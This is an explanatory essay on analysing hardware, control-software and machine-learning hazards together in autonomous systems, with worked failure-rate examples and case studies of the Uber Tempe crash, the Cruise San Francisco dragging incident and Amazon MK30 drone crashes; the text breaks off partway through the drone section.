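# Analysing hardware, control software and machine learning hazards together in autonomous systems

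## How hardware, control software and learned components fail

Some autonomous machines have operated without continuous human control for decades. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of London's Docklands Light Railway, where physical barriers keep people off the tracks and a signalling system controls the traffic. Robotaxis, delivery drones and pavement robots have no such barriers, and many rely on machine learning to detect people nearby. Older machines could fail because parts broke or because of mistakes in design or code. With machine learning, software can also produce wrong outputs while working exactly as its developers built it. Engineers developed separate methods for analysing these sources of harm, but a single accident can involve more than one of them.

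McDermid and colleagues describe an autonomous system as a repeating cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. In a delivery robot that must brake for people, for example, a camera senses the surroundings, and a learned component (software trained on data rather than written as rules) detects people in the image. Conventional control software then decides when to brake, and an actuator applies the brake. As a backup, an ultrasonic sensor triggers the same brake when anything comes very close, regardless of what the learned component has reported.

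In safety engineering, a hazard is a state of the whole machine that can lead to harm, whatever caused it. One example is a robot moving towards a person with too little room left to stop. A seized brake motor, a wrong formula in the code or a failure to detect the person can each put the robot in that state, which is the reason to analyse them together.

### Parts that break

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, narrowly defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time through physical degradation. Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, quotes the definition and warns that "random" here does not have its statistical meaning: "It means that your kit breaks." Nobody can predict when a particular brake actuator will fail, but small manufacturing differences spread the failures of many actuators over time, and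 their overall rate is predictable.

NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of the US standards institute's engineering handbook, defines the failure rate as the rate at which the units still working at a given instant are failing. If F(t) is the share of the population that has failed by time t, and f(t) is the corresponding probability density, the failure rate is

h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t)).

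A product's failure rate often follows a bathtub-shaped curve over its life. IEEE's *Failure Rate* describes three stages. The rate falls early on as defective units drop out, stays roughly constant in the middle, and rises as fatigue and corrosion set in. Only the middle stage can be described by a single number. Electronics makers usually quote it in FIT (failures in time). According to Texas Instruments, one FIT is one failure per billion device-hours.

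A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so manufacturers add up hours over many devices. If 10,000 actuators run for 1,000 hours each and five fail, that is five failures in ten million hours, or 500 FIT. This rate is equivalent to one failure per two million hours (about 228 years), but it only describes how often actuators fail during their useful life. Each actuator will wear out long before it reaches two million hours.

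It also matters whether anyone notices a failure. If a robot stops for people all day, someone will quickly notice that its main brake is dead. The ultrasonic backup could be dead for months without anyone noticing, because the robot seldom needs it. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, uses the term "latent failure" for a failure that nobody detects when it occurs. The relevant period for such a failure is the whole interval between one moment when the part is known to work and the next.

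### Code that repeats its mistakes

If the robot's control software calculates stopping distance with a friction value for dry, level pavement, the robot will brake too late on a wet downhill ramp. It will do so every time it descends that ramp at the same speed in the same rain, as will every other robot running that program. A second computer running the same code would not prevent the error, because it would make the same calculation.

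A systematic fault is a mistake in specification, design or code that produces the same failure whenever its conditions recur. In the IEC 61508 wording that Ladkin quotes, a systematic failure has a deterministic link to its cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or similar factors can remove it. Replacing the computer with a new one of the same type therefore doesn't help. Engineers can produce the failure at will by simulating its cause, which they can't do for a bearing that will wear out next year.

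The same definitions say that systematic failure rates "cannot be accurately statistically quantified", because nobody can easily predict the events that lead to them. An engineer who knew about the wet ramp would correct the friction value rather than estimate how often ramps are wet. The faults still in the program at delivery are therefore mostly those whose conditions nobody has thought of, and there is no obvious way to count how often an unknown condition occurs.

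So the standards require a rigorous development process instead of a numerical failure rate. An integrity level is a grade that sets how rigorously engineers must develop a safety function. In cars, the grades run from ASIL A to the most demanding, ASIL D, depending on how severe, frequent and controllable the dangerous situation would be. Texas Instruments (2023), describing its own safety chips, states that these systematic ratings have no FIT rate and represent levels of procedure and process. The FAA takes a similar approach for aircraft. Its guidance distinguishes a failure, where a component stops working as intended, from an error, such as a mistake in requirements or design. It relies on "development assurance", which is planned work to find and correct such errors.

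In *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, Liu, Ma and Lane (2026) identified 636 events that potentially involved digital control equipment in reports from US nuclear plants between 1997 and 2023. Hardware was involved in 489 of them and software in 178. But the databases do not consistently record how many devices were in service or for how long, so these counts cannot be converted into failure rates. Liu and colleagues conclude that the records can help analysts choose which failures to consider, but cannot yet support routine estimates of component reliability. They also note that errors in configuration, setpoints and logic do not correspond directly to classical hardware failure rates. A young robotics company is unlikely to have better data, since nuclear plants have been reporting their failures in detail for decades.

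### Detectors that misjudge

The robot's person detector is a neural network. Its developers collected images, had people draw boxes around the pedestrians, and ran an algorithm that adjusted the network's weights until its outputs agreed well with the boxes. Suppose that on the street it misses one person in 10,000. A reviewer could read every line of the program without finding a mistake. Safety engineers call this a functional insufficiency, meaning a limit of a function that can cause harm even when nothing is broken. A triggering condition is a circumstance that turns the limit into dangerous behaviour, such as low sun behind a pedestrian.

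Some errors are unavoidable because the image is ambiguous, especially for distant objects or in fog, rain and poor light. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) adds several causes that arise in training. Training images may leave gaps in the operating domain, the range of places, weather and other conditions in which the machine is meant to work. Learning algorithms tend to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases to do better on common ones. People sometimes misplace or omit the boxes that mark objects in training images. A network can also learn an accidental pattern, as when a system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. The National Academies conclude that learned perception will never be perfect and that designers have to plan around its errors.

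IEC 61508 classes any failure that is not a random hardware failure as systematic, so a missed pedestrian would be classed with the wet ramp. This is partly right, because a trained network will normally give the same output for exactly the same image. But exactly the same image never recurs on a street, and nobody can list all the images on which the network will fail. More importantly, knowing a triggering condition doesn't remove it. Developers may know that their detector does worse in glare, retrain it on thousands of glare images, and find that it does only somewhat better. It therefore makes sense to ask for the detector's error rate over many encounters, whereas it wouldn't for a bug that someone could find and fix.

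The miss rate is hard to estimate. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the chance of getting through 30,000 independent encounters without a miss is 0.9999^30,000, or about 5%. So a developer who wants 95% confidence that the rate is no worse than one in 10,000 needs about 30,000 encounters with no misses. Those encounters must also resemble the ones the robot will meet later, which is harder to achieve.

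### Converting between the units

The actuator has a failure rate per hour, the detector has a miss probability per encounter, and the control software has no agreed number. An analyst who wants to compare the brake with the detector has to bring in a fact about the robot's surroundings, namely how often it meets people:

misses per hour = miss probability per encounter × encounters per hour.

If the detector misses one person in 10,000 and encounters two people an hour, it misses 0.0001 × 2 = 0.0002 people an hour, or 200,000 FIT (failures per billion hours). The example actuator's rate was 500 FIT, so the detector fails 400 times as often. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each work 2,000 hours a year would have, on average, about one actuator failure and 400 missed people a year.

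A missed person may not be injured, since people can step aside and the ultrasonic backup may trigger the brake. The result also depends heavily on what counts as an encounter. A camera produces many images a second, and a detector that overlooks someone in one image may find them in the next. The conversion only makes sense if "miss" means that the detector fails to report the person in time for the robot to stop. A per-image error rate from a benchmark therefore can't be used directly in the formula. Multiplying several per-image rates together doesn't work either, because consecutive images look alike and their errors aren't independent.

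The detector's failure rate also depends on where and when the robot operates. Suppose the detector misses one person in 18,000 in ordinary light and one in 2,000 in glare. If a tenth of all encounters happen in glare, the average is one in 10,000, as before. If the operator then moves the robot to an evening route where half of the encounters happen in glare, the average rises to about one in 3,600. With the same two people an hour, the 200,000 FIT becomes roughly 556,000, although the network's weights have not changed. The National Academies treat this as one form of distribution shift, a mismatch between the data used in training and the data met in use. Conditions such as heat and vibration also change an actuator's failure rate, but a new delivery schedule would not normally be expected to nearly triple it.

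A failure rate per hour can also be converted into a probability of failure per use. Suppose the ultrasonic backup has a failure rate of 500 FIT (0.0000005 failures per hour) and a technician tests it every 1,000 hours. A failure is equally likely at any point between tests, so a sensor that fails goes undetected for half the interval on average. The probability that the sensor is not working at a random moment is therefore about 0.0000005 × 1,000 / 2 = 0.00025, or one in 4,000. Halving the test interval would halve this probability.

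### Four ways of looking for trouble

A fault tree starts from the hazard and works backwards through AND and OR gates to basic events, such as the failure of a single part. Analysts can combine the probabilities of these events to calculate the probability of the hazard. The method suits hardware best, because failure rates are available for hardware.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. The analyst lists every component, every way it can fail, and how each failure affects the machine. The method was designed to analyse broken parts one at a time.

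The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) originated in chemical plants and was designed to find deviations from what the designers intended, whatever their cause. Analysts combine each flow or function with guidewords such as "no", "more" or "late", then ask what would happen if, for example, braking came late.

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst first draws the control loop and looks for commands that would be unsafe because they are missing, wrong, badly timed, or too long or too short. The analyst then asks how each could come about. STPA was built to find faults in control and interaction, including those that occur when every part works as designed.

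In *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, guidance from the University of York, Hawkins considers FMEA and brainstorming not particularly effective for finding the hazards of self-driving vehicles, mainly because traffic situations are so numerous and varied. Hawkins names HAZOP and STPA as the two most common choices. For one automated lane-centring system, Hawkins reports that analysts found 113 hazardous malfunctions by applying seven guidewords to 24 functions, and over 1,000 distinct causal factors by using STPA. Neither method by itself assigns probabilities to the malfunctions or causal factors it identifies.

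A small fault tree for the robot shows what happens when someone wants that probability. If a healthy ultrasonic sensor always triggers the brake in time, the robot fails to stop only when the actuator fails, OR when the detector misses a person AND the backup is dead. The AND gate multiplies 0.0002 per hour by 0.00025, giving 0.00000005 per hour, or 50 FIT. The OR gate adds the actuator's 500 FIT, for a total of 550. Adding a cheap backup appears to have reduced the detector from the dominant problem to a minor one.

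This tree has two problems. It has no branch for the wet ramp, and an analyst who added one would have no number to enter. Leaving the branch blank has the same effect on the total as entering zero. The multiplication also assumes that whatever makes the detector miss is unrelated to whatever disables the backup.

### The early case against ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for functional safety, meaning protection against malfunctions. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined the first edition, from 2011, and found five places where it did not fit machine learning.

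Salay and colleagues wanted a wider definition of a hazard, because the existing one covered only harm from malfunctioning behaviour. A driver who overestimates the car's assistance and stops watching the road can come to harm even when nothing malfunctions. They also asked for tools to find faults peculiar to learning, such as a flawed training set. A more basic difficulty was the assumption that engineers can fully specify a component and check each step of development against the specification. A learned component has a training set in place of a specification, and a training set is always incomplete. It isn't obvious that anyone could write a complete specification of "pedestrian". Salay and colleagues suggested partial specifications instead. For example, if no pedestrian is over nine feet tall, developers can use that to reject some false detections.

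Some developers had trained a single network to turn camera images directly into steering commands, which leaves an assessor no stable components to examine one by one. Salay and colleagues recommended that the standard not encourage this. They also reviewed the standard's 34 software techniques for individual units of code and judged that about 40% could not apply to a learned component at all. A rule against using one variable name for several purposes, for instance, has no meaning for a table of network weights. Other techniques could still apply, including fault injection, in which testers deliberately corrupt a system to see what it does.

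That 40% is one team's judgement about a standard that has since been revised, and it reflects how far the standard assumed ordinary programming more than how dangerous learned components are. The team's argument about specification has held up better. They seem too optimistic, though, in concluding that existing failure analysis applies because a learned component fails like any other software, by giving a wrong output for some input. An analyst can write "person not detected" in an FMEA table, but the table also needs the circumstances in which this happens, and those are missing for a learned component.

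Seven years later, McDermid and colleagues keep the established methods and add to them. The phase of their process that deals with hazardous failures uses classical FMEA and also considers misclassifications and missed detections by learned components.

### How the failures combine

Putting the failures in one table is not enough if they affect each other. They can do so in four ways.

A failure in one component can cause another to fail. A scratched or ageing camera lens blurs the images sent to the detector, which was not trained on images like these. The detector then misses more people, so the system may not brake for them. An FMEA of the camera might rate the degraded image as minor because the camera still delivers a picture, and leave the increase in missed people to another team's analysis.

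One component can hide another's failure. Suppose a loose connector makes the camera drop images, and the control software fills each gap by repeating the last good one. The programmers meant this to smooth over brief interruptions, but it also prevents an alarm, so a hardware failure that should have been obvious becomes latent. The detector keeps processing an old image of an empty pavement, although someone may have stepped onto it since.

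One failure can also remove the safeguard against another. The dead ultrasonic sensor and the failure to detect a person can cause harm together, but neither does alone. Learned components can weaken safeguards less visibly. The National Academies discuss detectors that check whether a machine is still inside its operating domain and prevent it from operating outside. If such a check uses a learned component to recognise fog, it will sometimes miss fog, and the machine will keep operating in the weather where its other learned components are least reliable.

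Finally, one condition can trigger several failures at once. Heavy rain can blur the lens, hide pedestrians under umbrellas and lengthen the stopping distance beyond what the control software assumes, and water may get into the ultrasonic sensor. Engineers call such a condition a common cause. It invalidates the multiplication that gave 50 FIT, because the detector and its backup tend to fail together.

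Liu and colleagues found that 31 of the 636 events in the nuclear records, about 5%, involved both hardware and software. The true share could well be higher, since the records gave no cause for 433 of the 489 hardware-related events. The FAA's guidance for aircraft treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable. Under that rule, the robot's designers could not claim the 50 FIT until they had shown that neither rain nor anything else would make the detector and the ultrasonic sensor fail together.

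## Two robotaxi accidents: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged an injured woman along a street in San Francisco. Investigators reconstructed both accidents to fractions of a second and found no broken part in either car. The sensors on both cars had detected the pedestrian well before the impact. The problem was how the control rules, some of which engineers had added for safety, responded to perception errors.

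### Tempe: changing labels and lost tracks

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018 it was heading north at about 45 mph, the speed limit, with one operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The road was dry, and there was street lighting.

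The perception software used data from radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It predicted each object's path from its tracking history (the positions where the sensors had already detected it) and a goal typical of its label. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane was usually given the goal of driving along that lane. The software gave no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary.

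Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history. The car's recorded data give the sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
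| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

After each change of label, the software had no earlier positions from which to calculate her speed, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for a new track to form, the software used the track and the label's goal to predict that she would travel along the left lane, beside the car. Neither prediction put her in the car's path. The car slowed slightly in the last few seconds, but only to prepare for a right turn at the next junction.

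Even the correct label might not have been enough. Uber's software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed, but only if the label stayed the same for long enough. Uber's operators told NTSB that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, so this was a known gap in the operating domain.

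After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to treat crossing mid-block as a possible goal. Uber then simulated the accident with the new version, which labelled the woman correctly at about 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The engineers knew which scene they had to fix, so the simulation is weak evidence about how the new version would handle a different one.

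### The one-second pause

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software had labelled the pedestrian as an unknown, stationary object and planned to steer around her on the right. Three tenths of a second later, it labelled her as a bicycle in the car's own lane, and there was no longer room to steer around her. This met Uber's definition of an emergency, because avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or a jerk (the rate at which braking builds up) of more than 5 m/s³.

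In an emergency, Uber's system began a one-second period that the company called action suppression. It held back from braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this period began. If the hazard was still there at the end, the system braked to avoid the collision if it could do so within the two limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard solely to reduce the severity of an unavoidable impact.

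Uber told NTSB that it had added the pause because of false alarms. A false alarm can make a car brake violently for no reason, and at 45 mph the car may then be hit from behind. The concern was reasonable for software whose labels changed several times in a few seconds. But a real hazard that the software recognises late looks much like a false one in the data, because in both cases an object suddenly appears on a collision course. The discarded tracks had delayed recognition, and the pause then delayed the response further. The control rule that Uber wrote to tolerate false alarms had removed the protection against late recognition.

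NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of the pause's effect. When it began, the car was about 22 metres from the woman. Tempe police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which gives a stopping distance of about 21 metres from 43.2 mph. Full braking at that moment would have stopped the car just short of her, or nearly stopped it in time if brake response time is included. However, Uber's system was not allowed to brake that hard, and its jerk limit was even more restrictive. At 5 m/s³, a car needs 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s², and the impact was 1.2 seconds away.

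If the system had started braking at once within both limits, the car would still have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph, instead of 39. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted afterwards, the impact speed would have been in the low twenties. So removing the pause without changing the jerk limit would have helped only modestly. An engineer reviewing either the pause or the jerk limit alone could easily have missed this.

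Uber has since removed the pause and reported no increase in false alarms. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so the result is weak evidence that the system can do without the pause at 45 mph, where Uber had needed it.

### Why Volvo's brakes were off

The XC90 came with Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking system, City Safety, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists and brake for them if the driver did not. City Safety switched off automatically whenever Uber's system took control, which Volvo had made possible for Uber.

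Volvo and Uber gave the NTSB two reasons why their systems could not run at the same time. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritise braking commands if both systems sent them at once. The first is a hardware problem and the second a control software problem, but the parts involved worked properly on their own.

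Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle to find out what City Safety would have done. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking automatically at 1.4 seconds. With no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

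These results are probably somewhat optimistic. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. The NTSB also reports that City Safety worked for pedestrians at up to 43 mph and could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph. The car was travelling at slightly more than 43 mph when the simulated braking began, so a 28 mph reduction would leave an impact speed of about 15 mph, rather than the simulated speed of less than 10. Even so, an impact at 15 mph is far less dangerous than one at 39, and City Safety's warning would have come more than two seconds earlier than the alert from Uber's system.

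By December 2018 Uber had changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo to prioritize the two braking commands, and City Safety now stayed on during automated driving. The conflict was therefore solvable, but Uber had tested on public roads without fixing it. The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's systems without replacing their full capabilities had removed a layer of redundancy.

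A safeguard lost in this way is easy to overlook. Removing a physical sensor, as on Amazon's MK30 delivery drone, changes the parts list, but City Safety was still in the car and still worked in manual driving. An analyst who examined only the equipment Uber had added would have had no reason to list City Safety, and one working from Volvo's documents might have counted it as active.

### The operator as the last safeguard

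With City Safety off and its own braking restricted, Uber depended on the operator. She had been told to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. Video from inside the car showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance down began about six seconds before impact, just before the radar first detected the pedestrian, and ended about one second before impact.

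The system's alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help. But the NTSB found that the operator had a clear line of sight throughout the last 5.6 seconds, and that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been paying attention.

A fault tree can overstate the protection a human operator provides if it puts the operator behind an AND gate, so that harm requires both a system error and a lapse of attention. If the operator were inattentive 1% of the time, the gate would reduce the calculated risk a hundredfold. On this trip she was inattentive nearly a third of the time, which would reduce it only threefold. The two failures also aren't independent. NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. She had already completed the same route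 73 times in automated mode. A long run of uneventful trips can make operators less attentive, even as it makes the system look safer.

Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried two operators, one to supervise the driving and one to record events on a laptop. After installing a simpler tablet, Uber gave both jobs to one person, partly so that it could put more cars on the road. Its cameras could show whether an operator was using a phone, but Uber rarely checked the recordings.

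The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's oversight of testing was weak. For a designer, the contributing factors matter more than the probable cause. With a more careful operator, the system would still have discarded tracks and suppressed braking, and one person would still have been its only backup.

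A search for broken parts would have missed these problems. NTSB's mechanical inspection found no defects that could have affected the car's performance. The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and technicians had recalibrated the sensors five days earlier. The following table is the author's analysis, not NTSB's.

| Analysis of Tempe | What it would have found |
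|---|---|
| Hardware alone | Working brakes, tyres, electrics and sensors. No failure to put in a fault tree. |
| Control software alone | A one-second delay in emergencies and a low jerk limit. Both look acceptable if most emergencies are false alarms and an operator is watching. |
| Perception alone | Unstable labels and poor path prediction for people outside crosswalks. This looks tolerable if the car can still brake hard at the last moment. |
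| All three together | Unstable labels make real hazards appear late, which is when the control software holds back the brakes. Volvo's braking is off because of a radar and command conflict, so the operator is the only remaining safeguard. |

### San Francisco: before the impact

In San Francisco there was nobody in the car. Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the car's behaviour. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and its scope excluded a review of Cruise's overall safety systems. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines of both investigations and drew more critical conclusions.

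On the evening of 2 October 2023 the Cruise car was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman crossed the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her into the path of the Cruise car.

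The Cruise car had been tracking the pedestrian for over half a minute. A learned model predicted the movements of everyone nearby, and about two seconds before the Nissan hit her, its predictions for the two were consistent with a collision. But the planning software only checked whether either path would cross the Cruise car's own, not whether the two would hit each other. Koopman also objects that the car gained 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds she was crossing its lane, because the model predicted she would be out of the way before it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for people in a crosswalk.

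The pedestrian landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent calculated that the car would have had to start braking as she landed to avoid her completely, but it started 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted when the Nissan struck her. That is hard to reconcile with its calculation, because the Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, which is nearly four times as long as the car needed. Exponent's finding that a human driver would probably have hit her too is better supported, because drivers typically take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and then need more than a second to stop.

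The perception software began to lose track of the pedestrian soon after the first impact, and last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the second. The car still braked because the software treated any occupied space directly ahead as a possible person, so in this case the control software did not need a correct label to apply the brakes.

### A frontal impact classified as a side impact

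After a collision, Cruise's software chose between stopping in place and moving out of traffic, based on what the car had hit and where. The software sorted objects into motor vehicles and vulnerable road users, and treated anything unknown as a vulnerable road user, so the unstable label caused no further problems. The location of the impact was more of a problem, because the software inferred it from the object's tracked position just before contact.

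At that distance the car's own body hid most of the woman from the lidar sensors, which detected only one raised leg, bent outwards towards the next lane. The collision software therefore placed her beside the car and classified a frontal impact as a side impact. Instead of the emergency stop it would have ordered for a frontal impact, it ordered a less drastic "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over to the edge of the road. The aim is to reach a minimal risk condition, the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a further crash.

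The car was already in the outermost lane, but Cruise's digital map marked the edge of that lane incorrectly, so the software did not accept the position as a suitable place to stop. The car came to rest 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman and set off again at 1.83 seconds. It travelled about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph with her underneath.

Exponent named the wrong impact location as the root cause of this second movement and the map error as a contributing factor. A fault tree for this accident would join the two with an AND gate, since correcting either would have kept the car where it was, but that gate would be misleading as a general model. If the car had been in an inner lane, a side-impact classification would have sent it towards the edge of the road even with a perfect map. The map error mattered only because the car was already in the outer lane, so correcting it would remove one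 route to the hazard but leave others open.

Cruise had a reason to prefer pulling over, because a stationary car can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Koopman notes that Cruise had already come into conflict with San Francisco over cars that obstructed traffic and emergency crews. Like Uber's pause, the manoeuvre reduced the problems caused by unnecessary stops but depended on the perception system interpreting the situation correctly.

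Human backup did not help here either. Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the software had recent evidence that a pedestrian had been hit and then lost from tracking, and that the car should therefore not have moved without a remote assistant's approval. Such a rule would leave more cars stopped in the road after minor bumps, but it would give a person time to look at the video.

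### What the wheels registered

The car had other evidence that something was underneath it. At 0.23 seconds after first contact, the left front wheel ran over the woman and set off the anti-lock braking system. The accelerometers recorded a peak deceleration of 1.17 g before the first stop. Once the car was moving again, her body resisted its motion, and traction control intervened at 3.8 seconds. Koopman, reading the published graphs, estimates that the left front wheel was then spinning at perhaps 20 mph, while the car itself never exceeded 7.7 mph. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

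The car finally stopped because the rotation of its left rear wheel had drifted away from that of the others. At 5.8 seconds, the accumulated difference put the car into a degraded state, which Cruise used to deal with malfunctions. Depending on how much driving ability remained, a car in a degraded state could finish its shift, return to base, pull over or stop. The software thus treated the effect of a trapped person as a fault in the car.

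This reverses the masking described earlier, in which control software conceals a hardware failure. In San Francisco no hardware had failed, and by luck a monitor meant for malfunctions limited the harm from a perception error. The response was also slow. Exponent describes it as an immediate stop, but Koopman points out that Cruise defined this mode as a gradual slowdown. The timing supports Koopman. The car took another three seconds to come to rest from no more than 7.7 mph, an average deceleration of at most about 0.12 g, compared with 0.44 g in the first stop.

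Koopman, citing Quinn Emanuel, reports that the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet without the wheel mismatch. The anti-lock event came 1.6 seconds before the car set off again. In principle, software that considered this event together with the loss of a tracked pedestrian could have kept the car still. Neither signal would be conclusive alone, since a wheel can ride over debris and trackers often lose people.

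### A defect in every car

The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless operation on 24 October 2023, accusing the company of failing to disclose the second movement. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders knew of the dragging by the morning after the crash but did not point it out in their first meetings with regulators. They relied on a video to show it, but connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly.

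In November Cruise recalled its driverless software containing the Collision Detection Subsystem, which detects a collision and selects the response. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, dates the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* to 7 November and quotes Cruise's description of the defect: after some collisions the subsystem could make a car pull over when it should stay still. Cruise said in a statement printed by Autonomous Vehicle International that it had developed a software update and installed it in its supervised test fleet.

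Cruise recalled 950 units and estimated that all of them had the defect (*Equipment Recall Report*, 2023). They all contained the same pullover rule, so the defect was a systematic fault.

Yet in December, a month after the recall, Exponent reported no evidence of hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the accident. This finding is compatible with the recall if "software fault" means code that does not do what its designers intended. Cruise's code did what they intended, but the design was unsafe. Koopman takes Exponent's finding as a reason to look for functional insufficiencies as well as implementation defects. The accident involved both an insufficiency, in locating a person close to the bumper, and a systematic fault, in allowing the car to move based on that location. An analyst who assigns the whole accident to one category will leave out one of these problems.

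The next table is again the author's analysis, not that of Exponent or Koopman.

| Analysis of San Francisco | What it would have found |
|---|---|
| Hardware alone | No failed sensor, brake or computer. At most, an area close to the car that the lidar sensors cannot see. |
| Control software alone | A pullover rule that works as specified, and a map error that seems likely to cause only an unnecessary move. |
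| Perception alone | Unreliable tracking near the bumper. This looks tolerable because the car brakes for unknown objects anyway. |
| All three together | The hidden area produces a wrong impact location, and the pullover rule then moves the car with a person beneath it. Wheel and braking signals could help to prevent this, but the software uses them only to manage the car's motion and detect malfunctions. |

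STPA is a practical way to reach the last row because it starts from unsafe commands. Moving off while somebody is under the car is unsafe whatever the cause, and an analyst who lists the possible causes has to consider the lidar's blind area, the impact rule and the map together. Estimating how often the car would do this is much harder. Quinn Emanuel describes the San Francisco accident as the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in over five million miles. Even if Cruise had driven all those miles with the same software in the same conditions, five million miles without an injury would show, with 95% confidence, only that pedestrian injuries of any kind occur less than about once in 1.7 million miles. A car can pull over with someone trapped underneath only after a collision, so the injury-free miles never tested the impact rule.

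## Amazon's MK30 delivery drone

A drone falls if its motors stop, whereas a robotaxi in trouble can usually stop where it is, as Cruise's car should have done. Amazon's MK30 has six propellers, takes off vertically and then cruises like a plane at up to 73 mph. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, it entered commercial service in November 2024 and drops packages of up to 5 pounds from about 13 feet. It weighs just under 80 pounds when empty. Since September 2024, MK30s have collided with each other, shut down in mid-air, and hit a cart, a crane, an apartment building and two cables.

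### Pendleton, December 2024

On 16 December 2024 Amazon was flying MK30s at its test range in Pendleton, Oregon. The first drone dropped its package at a dummy house and flew back to its landing pad, but it cut power to all six propellers 217 feet above the ground. Four minutes later a second drone did the same at 183 feet. *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report reprinted by Claims Journal, gives these details. Ignoring air resistance, an object dropped from 217 feet hits the ground in less than four seconds, at about 80 mph.

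RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB's probable cause, an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power. The drone measured altitude with lidar, which times the echoes of its laser pulses. DroneDJ (2025) reports that the update had made the lidar more sensitive. An echo from 217 feet (66 metres) away takes 0.44 microseconds to return, while one from a raindrop a metre away takes less than 0.01 microseconds.

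Amazon declined to tell Bloomberg how its altitude sensing works, so nobody outside the company can check the exact logic. The published accounts fit this sequence:

1. The update makes the lidar accept weaker echoes.
2. Something other than the ground, possibly rain, returns an echo from close to the sensor.
3. The software calculates a height near zero.
4. The landing logic treats that height as a touchdown.
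5. The software commands the motors to stop, and no other signal blocks the command.

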